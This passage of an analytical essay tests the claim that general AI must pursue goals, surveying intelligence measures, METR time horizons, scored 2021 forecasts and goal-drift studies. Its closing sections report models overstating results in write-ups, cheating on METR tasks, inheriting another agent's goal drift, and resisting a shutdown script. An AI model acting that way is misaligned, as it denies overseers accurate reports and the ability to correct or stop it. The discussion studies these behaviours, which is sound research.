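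Circularity is usually less obvious than that. Suppose researchers test ten models, five of them do well on a broad exam, and only three of those five pursue goals, which is a poor result for the thesis. A defender then looks harder at the two that don't pursue goals, finds that they relied on memorised tricks, and stops calling them general. Every model still counted as general now pursues goals. The defender may be right about those two, but the new result doesn't support the thesis unless the defender looked just as hard for tricks in the other three.

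The philosopher Antony Flew called this the "no true Scotsman" move, and it is closely related to monster-barring. In the usual telling, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears that Angus from Aberdeen does, he answers that no *true* Scotsman would. His answer would be more defensible if "Scotsman" meant someone born in Scotland, because a birth certificate can be checked without asking about porridge. The restricted thesis likewise needs a way to check whether an AI is general without asking whether it is consequentialist.

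### When a solved task turns out to be shallow

Yudkowsky saw part of this danger. People have long complained that once a machine can do something, it no longer counts as AI. In a later session of the 2021 debates, with Ngo, he described a "valid sibling" of that complaint. He said that tasks that need surprisingly shallow thought "are precisely the things that Reality surprises you by telling you" AI can do early.

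He is describing a real selection effect. If an estate agent misjudges some prices, the houses that sell unexpectedly fast will mostly be the ones priced too low. Similarly, the tasks that AI masters sooner than expected will mostly be ones whose depth people overestimated, so it is often correct to reclassify them. But a defender can give the same explanation after every success, including one that should refute the thesis.

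Yudkowsky attributed only part of each surprise to shallowness. He took GPT-3 as some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he expected and some evidence that GPT-3's task was shallower than he expected, but he gave no way to work out how much of the surprise to attribute to each. He also thought AlphaGo was probably thinking more deeply than Deep Blue, though less deeply than some people had believed Go would require.

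His account partly avoids circularity, because he described signs of deep thought without mentioning goals. They include throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask, all in fields where nobody can supply a billion training examples. He also ranked some fields by depth in advance, and that ranking could turn out to be wrong. He expected mathematics to be shallower than science, and said he would be astonished if an AI designed nanotechnology by thinking trillions of thoughts "too shallow to notice humans".

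Another of Yudkowsky's answers is less reassuring. Ngo imagined training an AI on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky did not think this impossible, but said that success would probably mean the training had gone "beyond the point of safe shallowness". It is fair to treat good science as a sign of depth, provided that it still counts as one if the AI scientist turns out to have no goals. But Yudkowsky also admitted that he could not absolutely rule out a skilful scientist that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute. A defender of the thesis could classify any AI scientist without goals as shallow, and so deny that it is a counterexample. To prevent this, researchers would have to test for depth before anyone looks for goals. In summing up the session, Soares listed whether "deep generality" is a good concept at all as one of two big cruxes.

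### Failure just outside the training data

Yudkowsky had already suggested such a test in Ngo and Yudkowsky. When Ngo described an AI with only a shallow understanding of how to affect the world, Yudkowsky replied that one could verify the shallowness by giving it an example "mildly outside the dataset and watching it fail". A researcher could score the test as the drop in accuracy between familiar and slightly unfamiliar problems. To use invented numbers, a model that falls from 95 per cent to 40 has probably memorised patterns, while one that falls only to 90 has learned something that transfers.

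The test doesn't refer to goals, but its result depends on what "mildly outside" means. AlphaFold 2 passes if "outside" means new proteins, as its CASP14 results showed, but fails if it means any other kind of problem. Yudkowsky also recalled that TransformerXL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), could handle about 4,000. Neither he nor Ngo found this tenfold increase surprising.

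With general language models, it is also hard to know what the training data already covers. Yudkowsky wanted to use the example of a future GPT-4 that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He then conceded that results from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown the two problems to be very close together, so his example of a shallow failure was doubtful when he offered it. The test is still the best match for the argument about unfamiliar obstacles, but researchers would have to set the distance between training and test problems before seeing the results.

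### Scoring generality

The most ambitious measure comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose informal definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments Yudkowsky quoted in 2008. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K(μ)*) × *V(π, μ)*.

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a game. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. Simpler environments get far more weight. A game that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, while one that takes 120 bits has a weight of about one in 10³⁶.

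Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, which scores very low because it does well at chess but badly everywhere else. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. AlphaFold 2 would score no higher, since it is useless in an environment without proteins. A recent language model should score much higher because it can learn the rules of many simple games from a few examples.

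Nobody can calculate the exact scores, though, because *K* is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

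A worse problem for the restricted thesis is that goals are built into the measure. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where an agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that plans two steps ahead does better than one that plans only one. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. This rule is very nearly *S(R(a))*, so at the top of the scale the thesis is true by definition, at least as a description of behaviour. Lower down the question is open, because the formula doesn't limit how an agent works inside. The rewards also come from the environment, so even a high score doesn't show that an agent has goals of its own.

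François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from one to the other. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio, roughly:

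intelligence = speed of acquiring new skills / (experience + built-in knowledge).

Chollet points out that, with unlimited training, a system could be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no power to generalise. The Alice who has memorised the routes in a hundred towns is an example, and this measure would distinguish her from Beth. AlphaFold 2 scores very low because it needed decades of solved structures and a design made for proteins, and it learns nothing new after training. To test general systems, Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles, which each require working out an unfamiliar rule. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private set, which humans find easy. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the low score in 2025 shows how skilled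 a system can be while still learning inefficiently.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" still measures skill but adds breadth as a second dimension. On this grid, AlphaFold 2 ranks at the top for performance but counts as narrow. Aguilera Briones notes that the grid put the leading language models of its time at the first general level, "Emerging AGI", and that none had reached the next, "Competent AGI". The grid fits the restricted thesis well because it separates *H* from *G*. However, somebody still has to decide which tasks make a system general, and a system could perform all of them using memorised patterns.

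*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scheme for measuring generality. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and hearing, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. AlphaFold 2 would score about zero because it can't answer questions.

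This score barely measures the pursuit of goals. Planning counts for 1 per cent of the total, and the example task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip. So if researchers found that models with higher scores pursue goals more persistently, that result wouldn't simply follow from how the score is defined. But much of the score has little to do with unfamiliar obstacles. A model gains as much from keeping a musical beat as from planning. The part closest to the argument for the thesis is "on-the-spot reasoning", which covers novel problems that learned habits alone can't solve. GPT-4 got 0 out of 10 for it and GPT-5 got 7. Both got 0 for storing new long-term memories, which would matter a good deal in managing a six-month project.

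*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a simple average, so strength in one ability can hide the complete lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also suggest rephrasing questions to catch companies that train on the tests, a mild version of Yudkowsky's test.

Aguilera Briones argues that the grid, the psychological tests and Chollet's puzzles measure three different quantities. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, and found that only a performance-based definition supported it. Someone defending the claim that capable AI must be consequentialist can already adjust how much generality the claim requires. If they can also choose the measure after seeing which models pursue goals, they can nearly always find one that excludes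 the counterexamples.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled professionals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that professionals first do most of the tasks to establish these times. An AI then attempts more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the time a professional would need for a task that the AI is expected to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. The AI usually works several times faster than the professionals.

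If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for any success rate *p*, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

The 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. Suppose two models both have a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours. If *β* is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is two hours, but if *β* is 0.5, it is only 30 minutes. Both horizons therefore matter when judging whether a system reliably overcomes obstacles.

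GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The leading models were therefore apparently near or above that limit, and a more precise figure for them would mean little.

Time horizons come closer than the other scores to Soares's condition of success at long tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem, and it does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. That makes the measure relevant, but by Soares's definition a system that finishes such a task already wants the result, so a correlation between time horizon and that kind of wanting would follow from the definition.

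The measure helps separate ability from unwanted goals in one respect. METR's staff look for runs in which a model scored highly by cheating, and they correct the results, so cheating shouldn't lengthen a model's horizon. Researchers can also count the cheating separately.

AlphaFold 2 shows why task length alone can mislead. It has no horizon on METR's tasks because it can't attempt them. But if METR added the slow laboratory task of finding a protein's shape, AlphaFold 2 would have a very long horizon in one domain without any persistence. Success on long tasks is evidence that an AI can cope with obstacles only if it has to face the obstacles that slow people down. A long horizon in software also doesn't establish generality, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

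| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | General models | Where goals come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure just outside the training data | Passes on new proteins, fails on all else | Unclear, since the data cover so much | Nowhere |
| Universal intelligence | Very low | Higher, but not computable | Every environment gives rewards |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Very low | 24 per cent for the best 2025 contest entry on ARC-AGI | Nowhere |
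| "Levels of AGI" | Top performance, but narrow | "Emerging AGI" | Nowhere |
| *A Definition of AGI* | About 0 | 57 per cent for GPT-5 | 1 per cent for planning |
| Time horizon | None on METR's tasks | Up to 16 hours or more | Long tasks reward persistence |

### Measuring goal-directedness without capability

Goal-directedness also needs to be measured independently of capability. If researchers call a system goal-directed because it succeeds at hard tasks, then capable systems will count as goal-directed regardless of how their minds work.

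MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. They therefore measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In simplified form, with *n* options at each decision, their measure is

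max over *β* of the average, totalled over all decisions, of [log *P_β*(choice) − log(1/*n*)].

*P_β* is the probability that an imaginary agent would make the choice if it pursued the goal with consistency *β* (not METR's *β*). At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it picks the best option more reliably.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best available prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. Its goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as far from random.

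The runaway mouse gets no cheese, so the score doesn't simply measure success, but it does depend on competence. When MacDermott and colleagues made a simulated agent on a small grid choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. An animal that badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell would look almost aimless. If researchers measured capability on the same tasks, the two scores would tend to rise together for this reason alone.

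One way around this is to compare what a system does with what it can do. Suppose one model can overcome nine out of ten obstacles when told to deal with each separately, but tackles only six when it meets them during a project. Another can overcome three and tackles all three. The first is more capable, but the second uses a larger share of its abilities in pursuing the goal. The thesis would gain support if this share rose with generality, but it need not.

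The choice of goal matters even more than competence. If the goal is an accurate structure, AlphaFold 2 should score very high, because assuming that it aims for accuracy predicts its output well. If the goal is to get biologists to accept its structures, it should score low in any case where a false structure would please them more. The measure therefore detects what Arbital calls pseudoconsequentialism as well as real consequentialism. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score when the goal is to produce its own outputs, so scoring a language model on its text reveals little. A system may also be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

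They suggest that researchers might find a system's true goals by changing its circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. This would give a better result for AlphaFold 2, which outputs the same coordinates whatever people do with them. Another possibility is to work out the algorithm inside a network, which would give direct evidence of whether it contains a forecast *R*, but they thought this research was still at an early stage in 2024.

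Their measure also needs researchers to run alternative strategies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but very hard in an office. But they also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through nearer ones, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer ones as towards the distant one. Researchers could therefore detect a year-long plan without waiting a year, provided they watched the right intermediate steps.

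### Why "pivotal" is harder

Researchers can at least test a system for generality, but whether it is pivotal also depends on the rest of the world. The theorem prover, for example, could save humanity only if aliens had made the right promise. Similarly, an AI might be able to disable every rival project when there are only three, all in known buildings. If the know-how leaks and there are soon fifty, the AI is no longer pivotal, even though its parameters haven't changed.

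It is also impossible to confirm beforehand that an act is pivotal. Even after the act succeeded, people would have to know that somebody would otherwise have built an AI that destroyed the world. No experiment could show that an act meets Arbital's older definition, which required a large difference a billion years later.

In the debate, Yudkowsky used the concept of a pivotal act in a way that makes it hard to find a counterexample. Ngo was interested in an AI that outputs only short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky joked that he could write a perfectly safe one himself, with a single line of code that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. He said he would ask of any serious proposal why the plan was hard to find. He argued that the AI was dangerous if finding the plan took a great deal of accurate reasoning about the world, and that otherwise the plan could not save the world.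 Ngo remarked that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default".

Yudkowsky's two answers are circular only if he judges the difficulty of the plan by the danger of the planner. He could in principle judge it by how long the best human teams take to find a comparable plan. But he also once said that the work is consequentialist, not the system that does it. On that view, any machine that outputs a plan for saving the world is consequentialist, whatever happens inside it.

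Researchers could instead look for a measurable proxy. Yudkowsky's standard was being "noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering". That is specific, but no human can yet build the machines he has in mind, so there is no human performance to compare with. Testers could set smaller design problems, but a collection of narrow tools might solve those without being able to combine the solutions.

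Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic and one that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure. Testers can partly assess both abilities, but an AI that can cause a catastrophe cannot necessarily prevent one. A "self-sustaining" AI acquires resources and defends its existence, so using it as the stand-in for pivotal power would put goal-pursuit back into the definition. "Recursive AI", which can do all the research needed to build a markedly better AI without human help, may be the closest match because it could give its owner a decisive lead, but that lead would not by itself stop anyone else.

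Money is also a poor substitute. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent.

A defender could replace "pivotal" with a specific feat and claim, for example, that no AI will run a whole AI research programme unaided until it also pursues outcomes nobody assigned it. Researchers could test that claim, but the test would not show that the feat is enough to save the world.

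## What the restricted thesis predicts before transformative AI, and how it has fared

Defenders of the thesis disagree about what it implies for existing AI. Some think present systems provide almost no evidence because they are below the capability level the thesis applies to. Others think that wanting things and succeeding at long tasks are nearly the same, so the two should already be increasing together. The first view fits the step form of the thesis and the second fits the gradient form, which is the only one that can fail a test before transformative AI arrives.

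### The step form and its one early commitment

Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) gives the first answer in full. It suggests dropping the word "AI", because the word covers both agents that plan and model the world as humans do and whatever current training methods happen to produce. Nobody would study the computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game from 2000 to learn how a language model works, and language models may be just as poor a guide to general AI.

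Ruthenis agrees with the critics that language models have no hidden schemer. Critics take this as a sign that general AI need not scheme either, while Ruthenis concludes that language models are not general. In the earlier notation, Ruthenis infers *not (H and G)* from *(H and G) → C* and *not C*. The inference is valid, but it is a fair defense of the thesis only if there is evidence besides the missing goals that these models lack generality.

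The essay does make one prediction that events could contradict. It claims that language models are safe and limited for the same reason, and that making them a thousand times larger with the same training would give them neither a will of their own nor the ability to invent whole new fields of science. A language model that made discoveries of that order without pursuing outcomes would refute this version of the thesis. But a later reviewer pointed out that nobody knows what counts as a language model here. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer, and a defender could say that this changed the training enough that the prediction no longer applies.

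The same reviewer thought it unfair to say that existing AI provides no relevant evidence, though he did not find the evidence reassuring. He argued that catastrophe requires a goal too complex to specify, situations that nobody can simulate and in which one mistake is fatal, and an AI capable enough to make that mistake. No present system meets all three conditions, so the theories that predict catastrophe also predict roughly the good behaviour people see. That behaviour is consistent with these theories, but it does not favour them over a rival that predicts the same thing.

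Another reader thought the right question was how much goal-pursuit each level of capability requires. People get work out of today's language models by asking for it. Systems this useful might instead have needed goals like those of a chimpanzee, which works for people mostly when they offer it treats. This observation is uninformative on the step form of the thesis, but on the gradient form it suggests that the required goal-pursuit rises more slowly with capability than it might have.

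### What the gradient form rules out

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares described the gap between AI that wants things and AI that doesn't as a matter of degree and already shrinking. He wrote that imagining an AI that succeeds at long tasks without wanting things more means imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

Some of this follows from arithmetic. If a task contains *n* obstacles and a system has a probability *r* of getting past each one and returning to its target, it finishes the task with probability *rⁿ*. To finish half the time, it needs an *r* of 0.933 for ten obstacles and 0.993 for a hundred. Any AI that manages longer tasks of this kind has therefore become more persistent, so longer time horizons alone do not test the thesis.

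A test needs to check whether a system pursues a goal that isn't part of succeeding at its task. Researchers could check whether the system keeps pursuing a goal after its user cancels that goal, or whether it pursues the same goal in unrelated tasks.

| | Assigned target, with obstacles in the way | Cancelled target, or one nobody assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient form, with Soares's further claims | Persistence rises with ability | Persistence rises with ability |
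| Rival forecast | Persistence rises with ability | Persistence depends on training and instructions |
| Step form | Nothing definite below the threshold | Nothing definite below the threshold |

A reader of Soares's essay asked for predictions that would set the theory apart, then gave a rival forecast of his own. He expected AIs to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most real-world agency to come from a surrounding program that repeatedly prompted the model to plan, criticise and act. He also predicted that somebody would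 offer a new defence of MIRI's views on the forecast date.

Even a prize-winning novel would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had no agreed measure of "tool-like". One defender thought that finding such a measure was almost the whole disagreement and would take many scientific insights. The forecaster replied that people could judge the matter well enough for a bet, for instance by polling researchers, and could leave the bet unresolved if the answer was unclear. He also asked what Soares had observed when he concluded that language models don't want much. That is a fair question, since anyone who can tell that wanting is absent today should be able to describe what evidence would show that it had appeared.

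A third reader thought Soares's argument applied better to planning than to design. An AI might produce a rocket design in one go, as a language model answers a question, while human engineers build prototypes and correct the specification. If that is right, AI could get much better at design without becoming more persistent. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that good designers try ideas, watch them fail and start again, which is the same struggle with obstacles on a smaller scale.

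### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

The 2021 debates contain several forecasts that people can now score. In one, Ngo said that mathematics is like Go and "therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky had the same sense, but noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics.

It has since fallen a long way. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had solved a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid's speed to become infinite, as Scientific American reported. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once.

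On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

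The 2021 exemption covered a shallow prover that had learned patterns through self-play. Claude is instead a large language model, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, and people use the same family of models to write programs and letters. A specialised prover would have confirmed that superhuman mathematics can be narrow, and nobody would have expected it to have goals. A general model is harder for defenders to explain because they can't dismiss it as narrow. If it also pursues no outcome of its own, it begins to look like the AI scientist that would refute the restricted thesis.

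The proof does not make it obvious whether Claude reasoned deeply or shallowly. Its length suggests that Claude relied on many patterns, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. But his statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also credits Claude with bold ideas. Alpöge had found a promising toy problem and steered the work towards the right analogue of it. Claude then proposed repeating a construction about √*X* times to study the primes up to *X*, a number Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". This sounds more like an idea than a pattern, though somebody who had memorised many proofs might conceivably have guessed it.

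In 2021 Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the hypothesis before the world ended. In 2026 he called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He said that earlier results might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance, over three decades. His theory had allowed defenders to say after a success that the problem needed only shallow thought, but those who accept his 2026 remark can't easily say that about the hypothesis. The two remarks are compatible if he is worried about the method. He expects it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

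Williams also mentions the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models able to solve the hardest problems would still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding means dealing with suppliers who cancel and relatives who quarrel, so on the gradient form it would be a much better test than mathematics or programming.

In August 2026, Claude also kept to one mathematical target for about eleven days, writing a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes. When Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Both runs fit the rival forecast, because Claude worked hard at what people had asked for and returned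 the problem to them when it could not solve it. But both accounts come from Anthropic and describe work that went well, so they provide little evidence of what Claude would do if somebody tried to stop it.

### Science and the other forecasts of 2021

Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable, correct science papers. His answer was still largely "nope" for GPT-5, which he imagined as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He also doubted that anyone would find a way to produce such papers with shallow systems within five years.

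The first language-model solution of even a fairly famous mathematical problem came nine months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the "nope" seems mostly right. The five years are now up, and the evidence from research is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

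Two research questions and one training method are a small sample, but they fit Yudkowsky's view that mathematics is shallower than science. They also fit a simpler explanation. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo guessed that science is harder to automate because humans have to judge the answers, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that a scientist must form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. If ease of checking matters most, mathematics would be automated first whether or not science requires a search over outcomes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need scientific problems whose answers are easy to check but whose solution still takes careful experiments.

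They also disagreed about how discovery works. Ngo described two pictures. In one, a scientist pursues a hypothesis deliberately, and in the other, discoveries come from flashes of insight that have little connection to their consequences in the world. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered that "the first model is true and the second one is false", and that people who have flashes of insight were looking where past success had taught them to look. Alpöge's story of the √*X* fits either picture, since training on earlier proofs could have taught Claude where to look without giving it any aim beyond the proof.

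Yudkowsky suspected that training without much general intelligence would stop short of a dull human's level at science. This forecast is harder to defend. Agents that can do all the engineering for a research project are well above that level, at least in this part of the work. Defenders who say these agents lack general intelligence must therefore accept that the forecast was wrong. If they instead grant that the agents are general, they can keep the forecast, but then the restricted thesis applies to the agents, which should show the goals it predicts.

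He forecast that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world, but there is no agreed date from which to count. The five years end in March 2028 if they start at GPT-4's release, and in August 2030 if they start at GPT-5's. Someone who thinks AI is still not near human level can choose an even later start. The end of the period is also hard to observe, because it comes when running the AI with more computing power *would* destroy the world.

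The further suspicion that adding more layers would not by itself produce true general AI has held up in one respect. Yudkowsky noted that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as DeepMind could with its game-playing program MuZero, and he expected dangerous AI to have a dial that people could turn up. Developers have since added one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes how reinforcement learning has produced models that do better with a larger reasoning budget.

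| Forecast in 2021 | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A shallow, goalless prover could beat humans | A general model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Not tested as worded |
| Mathematics is shallower than science | Mathematics fell first | Right, but cheap checking also explains it |
| GPT-5 will not write correct science papers | Major results came later, from other models | Mostly right |
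| Without general intelligence, AI stays below a dull human at science | Agents do all the engineering for research projects | Wrong, unless the agents are general |
| Less than five years near human level | No agreed starting date | Open |
| More layers alone will not be enough | Developers added reinforcement learning | Plausible, but nobody tried layers alone for long |

The forecasts in the table test Yudkowsky's picture of depth. None of them concerns how persistently an AI of a given ability will pursue a goal, so the link from depth to goals needs other evidence.

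### Experiments on persistence

The most direct evidence comes from studies of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that were assigned a goal, such as making profits or reducing emissions, and pressured to pursue a competing one. Every agent drifted, and drifted more after working longer on an instrumental goal. The amount of drift varied widely between models, and differences in capability did not fully explain the variation.

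A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reported that most leading models held steady under this kind of pressure, which is the direction the gradient form predicts for assigned goals. But when the researchers gave these models a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many of them drifted too and failed to correct course. An agent that wanted its original outcome in Soares's sense should have treated the weaker agent's mistakes as one more obstacle to it. The models that drifted seem instead to have taken their goal from the text in their context, whatever its source.

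Better models also persist better at plain, repetitive work. *Push Your Agent* (2026) reports tests in which agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items in software repositories, with nine tasks at each size. Stronger models did better, but success still fell sharply as the target grew, and agents kept submitting duplicates or stopping too early. An ordinary control program that tracked progress cut the duplicates to zero with every model and gave the steadiest results on large targets. In these tests, then, persistence rises with ability, as the gradient form implies, but much of it can also come from outside the model, as the rival forecaster expected.

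*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers some evidence on whether such agents contain anything like the forecast *R*. It examined the internal states of one model as it moved around simple grids towards a goal. These states encoded a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal. Before the model reasoned in words, they also carried information about longer plans, and afterwards they mostly concerned the next move. Changes to the grid that were irrelevant to the goal hardly affected the model's behaviour, but objects that merely looked like goals distracted it. This is better evidence of planning than AlphaFold 2 gave, but it concerns one agent with an assigned goal, so it can't show how goal-pursuit changes with capability.

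### Whether failures become more coherent

Hägele and colleagues asked a different question. When a model does something other than what people wanted, is it consistently pursuing the wrong goal or just being erratic? They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The error of a model that always gives the same wrong answer is all bias, while the error of one that gives a different wrong answer each time is mostly variance. The paper's measure of *error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

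They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than usual were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

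The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less coherent than those of smaller models or about the same, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they got closer to the right point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

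This result is weaker evidence against the gradient form than it looks, because error-incoherence is the fraction of error that comes from variance, and that fraction can rise while a model steers better. In an invented example, a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, 80 per cent of it variance. Incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, yet variance itself falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02. The large model is less prone to missing in the same direction every time, and it reaches the intended target far more reliably, as Soares's near-tautology predicts.

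The result therefore counts more against Soares's further claim, that capable AIs will come to want something other than what people trained them to want. It is limited evidence even against that claim, as the paper mostly acknowledges. The researchers could measure bias only where they knew the right answer, so they would not have noticed a hidden goal that left the answers correct. They also thought their tasks specified the intended goals well, and they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if the training goals are badly chosen.

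They also argue on theoretical grounds that almost none of the systems that change over time optimise one fixed quantity. That is true but proves little about trained networks, because almost no random system writes grammatical English either, and training finds the ones that do. Their stronger argument is that errors build up over a long run of actions unless something corrects them, and many actions in the real world are irreversible. Averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance in proportion to their number, but an AI can't average several attempts at an irreversible action such as sending an email.

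The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. Yudkowsky had thought that human departures from ideal consistency start to shrink around Einstein's level of intelligence. The survey suggests the opposite, but it measures how people see intelligent beings, and observers may find a clever person's aims harder to follow.

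### Shutdown, shortcuts and an attack

Resistance to shutdown would be much clearer evidence of goals that people cannot switch off. Schlatter and colleagues had models work through a series of questions, and partway through, the models learned that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The researchers concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and some situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this but finds that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The experiment bears mainly on whether some models resist in some situations, which the paper separates from the claim that future models will resist when this would lead to an existential catastrophe.

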